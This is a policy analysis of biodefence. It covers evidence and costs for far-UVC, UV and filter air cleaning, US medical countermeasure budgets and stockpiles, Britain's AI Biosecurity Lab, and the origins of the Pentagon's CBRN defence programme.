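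Far-UVC lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which penetrates living skin and eye tissue very little, so they can be used while people are in the room. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a continuous release of bacteria into a 32 m³ chamber with 3 air changes an hour. Five lamps reduced the live bacteria in the air by 92%. Leaving only 8% requires clearing bacteria 12.5 times as fast, equivalent to 37.5 air changes an hour, so the lamps added the equivalent of about 35. Brighter lamps achieved a 98.4% reduction, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour.

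Flu viruses and coronaviruses are easier to inactivate with this light than those bacteria were. But the chamber was small, empty and well mixed, and Eadie and colleagues warn that the reduction may be significantly smaller in a real room. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of four ceiling lamps in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. Lerner and colleagues put the effect on airborne mouse norovirus at 2,960 equivalent air changes. So many changes add little in practice, because 184 would already bring the classroom risk below 0.05%. Most of the remaining infections would come from close conversation and touch.

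Glycol vapour is the least familiar method. A dispenser releases triethylene glycol, an ingredient of theatrical fog, usually at concentrations too low to see, and the chemical inactivates microbes by drying them out. In ventilated test rooms, it provided 9 to 17 equivalent air changes against a harmless virus. Trials in hospitals and barracks in the 1940s found fewer microbes in the air, but it was unclear whether the vapour reduced infections.

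### Tuberculosis wards and 1940s classrooms

The clearest field result comes from guinea pigs that breathed air from a tuberculosis ward. Eadie and colleagues report that 35% of the animals became infected without upper-room ultraviolet light and 9.5% with it. The animals could catch the disease only through the air, and all their air came from the ward. Trials on people are harder to interpret because people move around.

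American schools tried upper-room germicidal lamps in the 1940s. An early trial found less measles and mumps in classrooms with lamps, but later trials did not repeat this result. Researchers have since blamed infections caught on school buses and in other untreated places. Ryan (2023), in *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students*, notes that results were slightly better when a whole building had lamps. In New Haven, investigators treated only some classrooms in each of eight schools and found no effect on absence over four and a half months.

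Ryan also analysed nine years of attendance records from one preschool that installed lamps in every classroom in December 1945. Absences from respiratory illness fell by a third to a half, except in high summer. They stayed low during the flu epidemic of 1946–47, which makes a run of healthy years a less likely explanation. But there was no comparison school, and the records came from the archive of a lamp manufacturer, which had more reason to keep favourable results than unfavourable ones.

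### Recent trials in care homes

Care homes are a good place to test air cleaning because residents spend most of their time indoors and are vulnerable to infection, but the results so far are disappointing.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports a trial in four Australian care homes that fitted ultraviolet units in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not in bedrooms. Each home had two zones, and the researchers switched the lamps on in one zone at a time, alternating over seven cycles. Zones averaged 3.81 infections per six-week period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. This is a 9% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase.

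A second analysis of the same data found 12.2% fewer infections a week, a statistically significant difference. Two of the researchers emphasise this result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026). It deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose this method of analysis only after the trial had run much longer than planned. The trial may have understated the benefit, since residents and staff could walk between treated and untreated zones.

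*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger English trial, which randomly assigned 95 care homes either to use portable HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual. Four homes withdrew, leaving 91. Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hay and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify buying the filters.

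Two air-quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, blame the equipment. They estimated in CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that the units cleaned the air only once or twice an hour, while US health officials recommend five air changes an hour. Their objection is strong, because the bedroom units ran on their quietest setting, at 60 m³ an hour. If a room already had two air changes an hour and a unit added 1.5, infections caught from the room's air would fall by about 43%. If only half of all infections were caught this way, the total would fall by about 21%, which is well within the trial's margin of error.

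Allen and Marr also suspected that many units were switched off. That seems less likely, because staff recorded the typical bedroom unit as in use on 97% of days. But no researcher visited to check, and staff said some residents moved the units or turned them off. Hay and colleagues doubt that homes would have accepted more or louder units. Their trial is therefore good evidence about the filters care homes will tolerate, but weak evidence about the effect of ten extra air changes.

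The Danish study *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) found 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without lamps. A home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms had only 31% fewer, which could be due to chance. Adding lamps should not reduce the benefit. The study compared single homes that the researchers had not chosen at random, and it counted urinary infections, which do not spread through the air. It lists the lamps' maker among its affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

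Two better tests are under way or awaiting results. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues) describes a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 848 conventional ultraviolet units in 12 French nursing homes. All the units are switched on, but hidden filters block the light in half of the homes each winter, so staff cannot tell which homes are being treated. The second winter ended in April 2026. Like the English and Australian trials, the French trial is large enough to detect a halving of infections but could easily miss a still worthwhile fall of a fifth.

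### Eyes, skin and ozone

Badly installed 254-nanometre lamps cause eye pain and sunburn-like skin damage, which are usually temporary. Upper-room systems need ceilings higher than about 2.4 metres, and preferably above 2.7, to keep the beam away from people.

Far-UVC avoids those immediate injuries, but the two main bodies that set exposure limits disagree about how much is acceptable over eight hours. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre, while the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) allows 160 for eyes and 480 for skin. This difference greatly affects performance. Eadie and colleagues got their 35 equivalent air changes at roughly the ICNIRP limit. The brighter test gave a peak dose of 415, within the ACGIH limit for skin but far above its limit for eyes.

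Evidence on long-term exposure to far-UVC is limited. Hairless mice showed no precancerous skin damage after 66 weeks at high doses. The only long study of people followed six eye doctors for a year, and they were exposed for less than seven hours a week on average. Lerner and colleagues therefore recommend upper-room lamps where people spend the whole day, and far-UVC mainly where most people stay briefly. Staff in those places would still be exposed for full shifts, so their doses need to stay within the stricter limit.

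Far-UVC also creates ozone by splitting oxygen molecules. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with scented cleaning products to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a poorly ventilated conference room, where four powerful lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. The paper reports no significant change with the single lamp recommended for that room, although average ozone rose by nearly 3 parts per billion relative to the lounge outside. Better ventilation reduces the build-up, and carbon filters remove ozone. Conventional upper-room lamps can also create pollutants when ozone comes in from outdoors.

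The workplace limit for glycol vapour is 10 milligrams per cubic metre, and some tests needed only about a thousandth of that. Some theatre workers heavily exposed to glycol fogs have reported throat and breathing symptoms, so people with asthma would be sensible subjects for the next safety study.

### Cost and upkeep

The next table estimates the yearly cost of cleaning the air in the 300 m³ classroom, which has a floor area of 100 m² if the ceiling is 3 metres high. The options in the first four rows are meant to provide about ten extra air changes. The HEPA unit prices come from Hay and colleagues, and the other prices come from Lerner and colleagues. The number of upper-room fixtures is an assumption.

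| Method | Equipment | Yearly cost per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made filter boxes | 4 boxes, replaced every five years | about $4 |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 3 fixtures, bought in bulk | about $9 |
| Glycol vapour | Liquid for 12 hours a day, excluding the dispenser | about $14 |
| HEPA units on the English trial's communal-room setting | 19 units | about $35 |
| Far-UVC | Enough lamps to disinfect the room | $110–215 |

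Much of the cost of the HEPA units is due to noise. A room would need far fewer units if they ran at higher speeds, but people turn loud machines down. Far-UVC is expensive because its lamps cost much more per unit of light and wear out sooner. The comparison slightly understates its benefit, since it would probably add more than ten air changes, but a school with a fixed budget could still protect many more classrooms with the conventional lamps.

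Every method also needs somebody to look after it. Portable cleaners usually have no reliable indicator that a filter is full, so owners replace filters on a schedule, too early in some rooms and too late in others. Even in the Danish study, a few lamps were found unplugged.

### A standard and a research programme

ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose standards guide the design of building ventilation, published Standard 241 in 2023. The standard sets a target for equivalent clean air per person, which varies with the type of room and doubles where people speak loudly or sing. A building can meet the target with any mixture of outdoor air, filters and tested air cleaners. *Film dosimetry for occupant exposure monitoring within Far‐UVC installations* argues that only germicidal ultraviolet can practically and sustainably provide that much clean air.

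The target applies only when a building is in "infection risk management mode". Bahnfleth (2024), chair of the committee responsible for the standard, explains in the presentation *ASHRAE Standard 241* that running in this mode all the time could use more energy and cost more. The standard leaves open whether a health official, the owner or the occupants should switch it on. That is reasonable for winter flu, but during an attack with an unknown virus, the order might come weeks after the first infections, and a building without the equipment could not operate in this mode anyway.

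The main American research programme is BREATHE, run by the health research agency ARPA-H. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* announced up to $156 million over five years for four teams. The teams are developing sensors that detect microbes in the air and software that increases ventilation or disinfection when the risk rises. The test sites include 60 schools, several daycare centres, emergency departments and military medical centres.

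This could reduce running costs, because a building would clean its air intensively only when it needed to. But at least two of the sensors are designed to detect specific microbes, so they could miss a new one, as BioWatch could. A cheap lamp that is always on may therefore be more useful against an engineered virus than a sophisticated one that turns on only when a sensor triggers it. According to rebuilding.tech, federal advanced research has no programme for filtration, far-UVC, glycol vapour or new respirators. BREATHE partly fills that gap, but most of its announced work is on sensing and control, and cheaper lamps and long-term safety studies still need a sponsor.

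### Installing before an attack

Air-cleaning equipment installed in advance can prevent infections before anyone detects an outbreak, while infected people may still have no symptoms. Suppose each infected person would infect three others on average, 60% of them in shared buildings, and cleaner air would prevent four-fifths of the infections there. Equipping every shared building would reduce the average from three to about 1.6. One initial case would then lead to about 9 new cases in the fifth round of infection, instead of 243. If only half the buildings were equipped, it would lead to about 62. The outbreak would keep growing in either case, but health officials would have more time to respond.

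Governments rarely spend heavily on an attack that may never come, but air cleaning has an advantage over most biodefence because it could also reduce colds, flu and COVID-19 every winter. Suppose 20 people work in the 100 m² room and each loses four days a year to respiratory illness. At the Federation of American Scientists' figure of $340 a day, this costs their employer $27,200 a year. Upper-room lamps at $900 would pay for themselves by preventing 3.3% of the illness, while far-UVC would have to prevent at least 40%.

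If the 9% reduction in the Australian trial is real and carries over from care homes to offices, the cheaper lamps are good value even if no attack ever happens. If the true reduction is zero, the lamps have no everyday benefit and the case for them as a defence is weaker too, because lamps that cannot reduce ordinary respiratory infections may do little against an engineered one. The lamps could still work better against a virus that spreads mainly through shared air, such as measles, than against colds, which people also pass on by touch.

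A government could settle much of this while it installs the equipment. It could fit upper-room lamps throughout several hundred randomly chosen schools, measure the air changes they deliver, and compare absences with those in schools due to receive the lamps two years later. Treating whole schools would avoid the weakness of the New Haven trial, and including that many could reveal much smaller effects than the care-home trials could detect.

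## Vaccines, drugs and stockpiles: the US countermeasures budget and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Clean air and respirators can slow an outbreak, but infected people need treatment, and ending the emergency often takes a vaccine. Governments use the term medical countermeasures for vaccines, drugs, antidotes and diagnostic tests for emergencies. The US health department had about $6.7 billion for them in 2025. Britain announced a much smaller programme in October 2026 that relies on AI to find threats and design treatments faster.

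### Why rare attacks leave no market

A company can sell a drug for high blood pressure every day, but a smallpox drug has no smallpox patients to treat. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Suppose such a drug costs $300 million to develop, the chance of an outbreak is 1% a year, and an outbreak would bring the company $1 billion in profit. The expected profit is $10 million a year, or $200 million over twenty years. That is less than the development cost, so the company would do better to develop something else. Yet if the drug would save 50,000 lives in an outbreak, it would save an average of 500 a year. The company also can't wait until an outbreak to start work, because development takes years.

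The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, cites this lack of a market in arguing for steady federal funding. Its members would receive much of the money, but the argument is sound, because a manufacturer has little reason to keep a production line open if the government stops ordering.

Products with an everyday use are easier to sustain. Neulasta and Leukine help cancer patients rebuild their white blood cells and also treat radiation sickness. The manufacturer of such a drug can hold the government's reserve and sell older stock to hospitals before it expires.

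### One smallpox drug from laboratory to warehouse

Tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, is a drug that stops the smallpox virus from spreading between cells. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported the early research. BARDA, the health department's agency for late-stage development, then helped pay for larger studies and manufacturing.

The first big order for tecovirimat came in 2011, when the government agreed to buy about two million courses for more than $400 million through Project BioShield, a fund that Congress created in 2004. BioShield can buy a product before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, which gives the manufacturer a customer during the most expensive years of development.

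The FDA approved tecovirimat capsules in 2018. There were no smallpox patients to treat, and nobody could ethically infect volunteers, so the agency relied on studies of animals with related infections and on safety tests in healthy people. Many countermeasures can be approved only this way, but this leaves doubt about how well they work in patients. In a later trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with mpox, a related disease, tecovirimat did not heal sores faster than a placebo. The drug may still work against smallpox, especially if patients take it early, but doctors cannot confirm that without an outbreak.

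The last stage is storage and replacement. The Strategic National Stockpile is taking over the capsules from BARDA and will have to replace them as they expire. The stock that a budget can maintain is:

courses in stock = yearly budget × shelf life ÷ price per course

ASPR runs both BARDA and the stockpile. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) allots $30 million to the capsules in 2026 and puts the need at $72.3 million a year from 2027. If a course cost $350 and lasted seven years, $72.3 million a year would maintain about 1.4 million courses, while $30 million would maintain 600,000. The shortage would develop gradually, as each year's purchases replaced only some of the courses that had expired.

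Up to thirteen products are due to make this move by 2029. Antitoxins for anthrax and botulism moved in 2025. The others include vaccines for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, two Ebola treatments and a burn dressing. A table in the budget shows the stockpile spending $2.8 billion on the thirteen products over five years. The text gives $854 million for moving and replacing products and does not explain the difference.

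The stockpile's budget has little room for new costs. More than half of the $750 million the president proposed for it in 2026 was for operations and upkeep, and the plan included nothing for flu antivirals. ASPR warns that products with no other customers could disappear if the stockpile cannot afford them, which would waste the money already spent developing them.

The stockpile has supplied treatments for real patients, though only a few at a time. In 2024 it provided an antitoxin for a Louisiana welder with anthrax, who also received antibiotics and recovered well. It sent anthrax vaccine for people who might have caught the disease while examining dead cattle in Wyoming in 2024 and Utah in 2026. ASPR counts 110 FDA approvals and clearances for products that BARDA supported. These examples show that the system produces usable medicines, but the response to an attack on a city would also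 depend on whether local health departments could hand them out in time.

### The list of material threats

BioShield can spend money only on threats for which the Department of Homeland Security has issued a "material threat determination", which it does when it judges that an agent could harm enough Americans to affect national security. The biological agents on the list include anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulinum toxin and the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats also qualify.

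BioShield had about $825 million in 2025, nearly two-fifths of BARDA's money. BARDA's other funds can support flu vaccines and treatments that work against several threats. But ASPR acknowledges that BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy countermeasures for other emerging diseases or support their late-stage development. The five-year plan includes $645 million for coronaviruses, the family that includes the COVID-19 virus, but all of it is for NIH research and none is set aside to buy finished products.

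Staff at Blueprint Biosecurity, writing for rebuilding.tech, call the list outdated and want Congress to remove the restriction. They argue that the government has been slow to add threats, and that developing one drug for each pathogen takes years and can cost billions. Their group promotes respirators and clean air, which would compete for the same money. The proposal would still help defend against unfamiliar viruses, because a department can't list a virus that hasn't been designed yet.

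Countermeasures can be narrow, so the stockpile may hold no approved treatment for a virus even if its family is listed. The FDA-approved Ebola vaccine and treatments, for example, are for the Zaire species of the virus. In July 2026, with an outbreak already under way, ASPR was planning to start work on countermeasures for the Bundibugyo species as needed.

The list does have advantages. It gives companies some confidence that the government will still want an anthrax vaccine when anthrax is no longer in the news, and it stops officials from spending the whole fund on the latest outbreak. The older agents on the list also remain dangerous. If Kaelber is right that altered versions of existing viruses are the more immediate danger, a first attack might well use something on the list. BioShield is also less rigid than its critics suggest, since about a quarter of its 2025 money went to broad-spectrum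 antimicrobials and rapid response to new threats.

Congress could keep most of the fund limited to threats on the list and set aside a fixed share for threats not on it. A fifth of BioShield's 2025 funding would be $165 million, nearly four times what BARDA's separate line for threat-agnostic development received in the 2026 plan. This split would preserve a market for makers of existing products and let BARDA buy protection against a new virus.

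### A need of $66.9 billion

The multiyear budget puts the cost of civilian countermeasures at $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026, the agencies would receive about half of that, leaving a gap of $33.5 billion.

| Agency or programme | Five-year need | With flat funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield | $37.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
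| Strategic National Stockpile | $8.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| NIH | $17.1 billion | $16.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| CDC | $3.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| FDA | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | None |

About 65% of the total is for emerging diseases and for threat-agnostic work, which includes broad-spectrum drugs, sequencing-based tests and vaccine technologies that scientists can adapt to a new pathogen. The largest amount for a single threat is $15.7 billion, for pandemic flu. Countermeasures against the listed biological agents need $7.3 billion, so the agencies' estimates are less tied to the old list than BioShield is.

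CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* described these figures as a request, but according to the budget's cover letter, they are estimates of need and do not replace the amounts in the president's budget. The agencies made the estimates without considering what else the government has to pay for. They also have a reason to estimate generously, because they would spend most of the money themselves.

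Some of the increases would be hard to carry out. BARDA's threat-agnostic line is $43 million in 2026. The stated need for 2027 is $4.86 billion, 113 times as much, and it drops to $1.05 billion in 2028. An agency could sign large factory contracts in one year, but it could not hire and train enough scientists in that time to supervise such an increase properly.

The Alliance for Biosecurity asks for much less than the stated need, even though its members would benefit from the spending. For 2027 it wants $2.8 billion for BARDA's three funds, about a fifth of the stated need, and $1.59 billion for the stockpile, about three-quarters. The industry presumably asks for what it thinks Congress might approve, so its figures are a better guide to next year's debate. The stockpile also makes up a much larger share of the Alliance's request than of the stated need.

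In another respect the gap may be too small, because the NIH figures for 2026 onwards include $1.7 billion a year in pandemic preparedness funding that did not exist in 2025. The budget's main table presents 2026 as the president's proposal, but the appendix describes this money as the agency's own judgement of need. Without this money, NIH's countermeasure funding would fall from $2.85 billion in 2025 to $1.80 billion in 2026, and the five-year gap would grow to about $40 billion.

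Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the budget lacks a coherent plan and that divided responsibility stops the government from setting clear priorities. His criticism matters most if Congress provides only part of the money, because the agencies list what they would do with full funding but do not rank it. It would be reasonable to maintain the stockpile first, since its 2027 shortfall is $1.3 billion, compared with $12 billion for BARDA. After that, funding factories and adaptable technologies would probably do more against an unknown virus than funding another drug for a single agent.

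### Antivirals for whole families of viruses

A broad-spectrum antiviral works against several related viruses. Many such drugs attack a part the viruses share, such as the enzyme that copies their genetic material. Others block a human protein that the viruses need. ASPR describes an NIH-funded drug of this second kind, which worked in mice against several viruses, including coronaviruses and enteroviruses. Viruses have more difficulty developing resistance to such a drug because their mutations don't change the human protein. But the patient also needs that protein, so side effects are a greater concern.

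Doctors could give a drug like this before anyone had identified the exact virus. BARDA runs the SMART Antiviral Prize to encourage companies to develop one. ASPR (2026) announced on 26 August that it had raised the prize's total value from $100 million to $150 million and chosen the first nine winners, who receive $2.5 million each. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million to teams that turn a chemical with some antiviral effect into a plausible drug candidate.

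A prize suits this early work because nobody knows which approach will succeed, and the later awards depend on reaching milestones. But $150 million would cover only a small part of the cost of taking several drugs through large trials and approval, so the winning candidates will still need a company or government to develop them further.

The choice of viruses also limits the prize's value against a pandemic. The prize covers the families that include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya, which spread mainly through mosquitoes, while the health department's analysis ranks emerging respiratory diseases among its highest priorities. The prize still makes sense because respirators and clean air don't protect people from mosquito bites, and dengue infects many people every year, so a drug would have some market outside an emergency. A second prize for a family of respiratory viruses would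 cover the more dangerous route of attack.

### The cancelled mRNA projects

In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. Scientists can change the instructions quickly without growing the virus. The department had already cancelled funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu in May.

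Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that a mutation could make them ineffective. He wanted to move the money to vaccines he believed were safer and would keep working as viruses changed. NIH is developing one such candidate, a flu vaccine made from whole inactivated viruses. ASPR reports that the vaccine gave nearly universal protection against a wide range of flu viruses in preclinical tests and has completed its first human trial.

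Critics replied that mRNA vaccines had prevented many severe illnesses and deaths even when they did not prevent infection. Mutation also weakens other types of vaccines, and mRNA vaccines are easier to update. Rick Bright, a former director of BARDA, argued that the cuts would leave Americans less prepared for the next crisis.

The critics have the better argument on emergency use. A vaccine that prevents most deaths would be extremely valuable against a new virus, even if vaccinated people could still catch it. Kennedy is right that a vaccine that already works against many strains would be better than a quickly made one that arrives after the outbreak starts. But a universal flu vaccine would not help against a new coronavirus, and the government could have funded both approaches. The health department still aims to have flu vaccine ready to distribute within 12 weeks of a pandemic being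 declared, which is harder with slower methods.

### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, has the more general target of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorisation of the first vaccine tested in a full-scale trial. Reaching 100 days would be much faster, but how much that would help depends on how fast the disease spreads.

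The next table uses the same doubling arithmetic as the sewage example. It starts when 1,000 people are infected, which is roughly when a sequencing programme might raise the alarm. The last column adds another 60 days for doses to be made and distributed and for people to develop immunity.

| Infections double every | Infected after 100 days | Infected after 160 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The main wave has probably passed | The main wave has probably passed |
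| 7 days | 20 million | The main wave has probably passed |
| 14 days | 141,000 | 2.8 million |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 40,000 |

If infections doubled every three days without slowing, they would pass 100 million in 50 days. A vaccine that arrived after 100 days would help mainly against later waves. Against a disease whose infections doubled every two weeks, it could prevent most infections.

The 100-day target therefore depends on measures that slow the disease. If respirators, cleaner air and staying at home lengthened the doubling time from seven days to 14, infections at day 100 would fall from 20 million to 141,000. Developing the vaccine 20 days faster without slowing the disease would leave about 2.8 million people infected by day 80. The two approaches work best together, because people will not tolerate severe restrictions indefinitely.

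A vaccine that has already passed early tests can reach people much faster. Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg cases on 14 November 2025 and asked the United States for an experimental vaccine a week later. A trial began on 8 December, 24 days after the cases were confirmed. It vaccinated 527 people, but the outbreak ended before the trial could measure how well the vaccine worked.

This suggests that governments should develop vaccines in advance for representative viruses from each dangerous family. An NIH network is doing this for nine families. When a related virus appears, scientists can change the part of the vaccine that matches the virus and reuse much of the safety and manufacturing work. An engineered virus might still differ so much from its relatives that the first version of the vaccine fails.

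### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government wants to use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's announcement of 24 October, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), lists these as the new organisation's first two tasks.

The UK government will provide £100 million for the lab. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits and give the lab access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models for biology.

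The lab will be an independent non-profit, which should let it hire specialists and make decisions faster than a government department. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, since it will need samples, secure laboratories and somebody who can act on its findings. The medicines regulator will also take part, partly to prepare rules for AI-designed medicines. Agreeing in advance what evidence these medicines need could save time in an emergency, even if AI does not speed up their development.

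The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab has no results to judge yet. The £100 million funding announcement did not specify the lab's director, site or start date, or how long the money had to last, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

The lab is part of a £165 million programme. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the other £65 million will strengthen disease surveillance and develop countermeasures for priority pathogens. The lab's usefulness may depend on this other funding, because an AI-designed vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured.

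### What AI can shorten

OpenAI's contribution builds on a programme it launched in May 2026, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The programme offers approved organisations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. The first partners include CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes for possible treatments.

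AI can shorten the search for a candidate vaccine or drug by scanning thousands of papers, suggesting which part of a virus to target and ranking possible molecules before anyone makes them. With the improvement in protein design that Kaelber describes, a team looking for an antibody-like treatment can test far fewer molecules.

AI saves less time where design was already fast. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication and gave the first trial dose about nine weeks later. Even an instant design would have saved less than a week of the 326 days. AI could save much more time on antivirals, which can take years to discover, or on viruses for which nobody knows what a good vaccine should look like.

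Trials are harder to speed up because they depend on how volunteers' bodies respond and how common the disease is. Suppose a vaccine trial has 30,000 volunteers, half of whom receive a placebo, and needs 150 infections to give a clear answer. If 0.5% of the placebo group becomes infected each month and the vaccine prevents 70% of infections, there will be about 98 infections a month across both groups, and the trial will need about a month and a half of monitoring. If the disease is a tenth as common, it will need about 15 months. AI can help choose trial sites where the disease is spreading and analyse the results quickly, but it cannot make volunteers develop immunity sooner or make a rare side effect appear in a small trial.

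Manufacturing has a similar limit. A factory that makes 50 million doses a month needs over 13 months to supply two doses each to 330 million people. AI may improve the yield or find production faults, but the factory, trained staff and ingredients must already be in place. BARDA plans to support yearly production runs to test facilities that could switch to making products for a new threat. In its flu budget, the stated need for keeping facilities ready rises from $97 million in 2026 to $1.5 billion in 2027.

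OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also says that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. It asks governments to fund testing facilities and production capacity. This is good advice, though governments would pay most of the cost.

### What credits are worth

Credits let the lab use a company's model for free, which is useful for reading research, searching sequencing data or running many AI agents on a design problem. They don't cover a scientist's salary, a freezer or an animal study.

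If the lab spread its funding evenly over five years, it would have £20 million in cash and £40 million in credits each year. Sixty staff at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £9 million, leaving £11 million for laboratory work. If testing each candidate cost £5,000, the lab could test 2,200 a year. The models might generate a million candidates, but better suggestions would help only by improving the choice of which 2,200 to test.

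The lab would probably have bought some model use anyway. If it would have spent £5 million a year, the credits free that much cash for experiments. The other £35 million a year in credits covers use the lab would not have paid for, so it is worth less to the lab than its stated price. The credits also cost the companies less than their stated value. If supplying £1 of model use costs a company 40p, £200 million in credits costs the two companies at most £80 million.

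Access may be worth more to the lab than the credits, because companies restrict some biological capabilities to approved users and the lab might be unable to buy them at any price. But OpenAI can narrow or withdraw this access, so the lab should keep its data and methods in a form that works with other companies' models and ask for a guarantee that access will continue during an emergency.

The lab's results should also be available to others. According to its application page, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* requires applicants to explain how they will share their results and gives priority to projects with a clear plan to do so. That is a sensible condition for public research, as long as the lab can withhold details that would help an attacker.

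### Should AI companies pay for the defence?

AI companies earn money from models that could increase the risk of a biological attack, and the public would suffer most of the damage. It is reasonable to ask them to pay part of the cost of defence, much as the United States has taxed oil to help pay for cleaning up spills. The companies also have staff and models that a government would struggle to reproduce. OpenAI accepts that models could increase misuse and argues that it should give defenders strong tools before less responsible people have them.

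The companies' share is harder to decide. Diseases emerge naturally, laboratories have accidents, and states could build biological weapons without AI. A vaccine factory protects against all of these, so taxpayers would have good reason to fund it even if AI companies did not exist.

Voluntary gifts are a weak way to make companies pay for the risks they create. A company chooses how much to give and can present the gift as proof of responsibility, while a competitor gives nothing. The gift also doesn't grow if the company releases a more dangerous model. A compulsory charge would spread the cost more fairly, and a lower rate for companies with effective safeguards would reward them for reducing the risk. The charge would still miss many people who run freely downloaded models, and officials would need a credible way to measure the safeguards.

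A lab that depends on money from OpenAI and Anthropic might also hesitate to publish evidence that their models help attackers. The risk is smaller because the models are also tested by Britain's separate AI Security Institute, which is getting another £120 million from the government. The lab should still disclose the terms of the companies' gifts, publish unfavourable results and pay its core staff from public money, so that it could stay open if a company withdrew its support.

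On those terms, Britain has good reason to accept the credits, which can support useful research sooner than a new tax could. But they would be a poor reason to reduce the government's cash contribution, because credits can't pay for the trials, factories and stockpiles that make a countermeasure useful.

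## Why CBRN defence is funded as national security: the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program

The health department buys vaccines and drugs for American civilians. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops them for troops, along with masks, detectors and protective suits. Its research budget was $1.2 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the health department's countermeasures budget that year. The programme has influenced civilian biodefence more than its budget would suggest, because civilian agencies adopted the military's way of grouping threats.

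### How four hazards came to share a label

In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, and within months both sides were giving their soldiers gas masks. The US Army set up a Chemical Warfare Service in 1918. Its specialists learned to detect poisons that soldiers might not notice, keep them out of soldiers' lungs and clean up the residue.

Cold War planners expected to meet nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on the same battlefields. These weapons work in different ways. A nerve agent blocks an enzyme that the body needs to control its muscles, a bacterium multiplies inside its victim, and a nuclear weapon kills mainly by blast, heat and radiation. But a soldier who survived any of them might have to keep fighting in contaminated surroundings, so armies made their gas specialists responsible for defence against all three and called it NBC defence.

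The US military services still had separate chemical and biological defence programmes when they faced Iraq in 1991, and shortages of protective equipment and vaccines alarmed Congress. A November 1993 law merged them under one Pentagon office, with the Army as coordinator. It also required a separate account for this work in each year's budget, which made it harder for a service short of money to shift funds from gas masks to aircraft.

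Terrorism then brought civilians into CBRN defence. On 20 March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. The next year Congress told the Pentagon to train police and firefighters in large American cities. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, officials also worried about "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Radiological threats were added to the nuclear, biological and chemical categories, and the term CBRN gradually replaced NBC. New civilian funding followed the same categories, including funding for BioShield, which depends on an official list of threats.

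### Keeping troops in action

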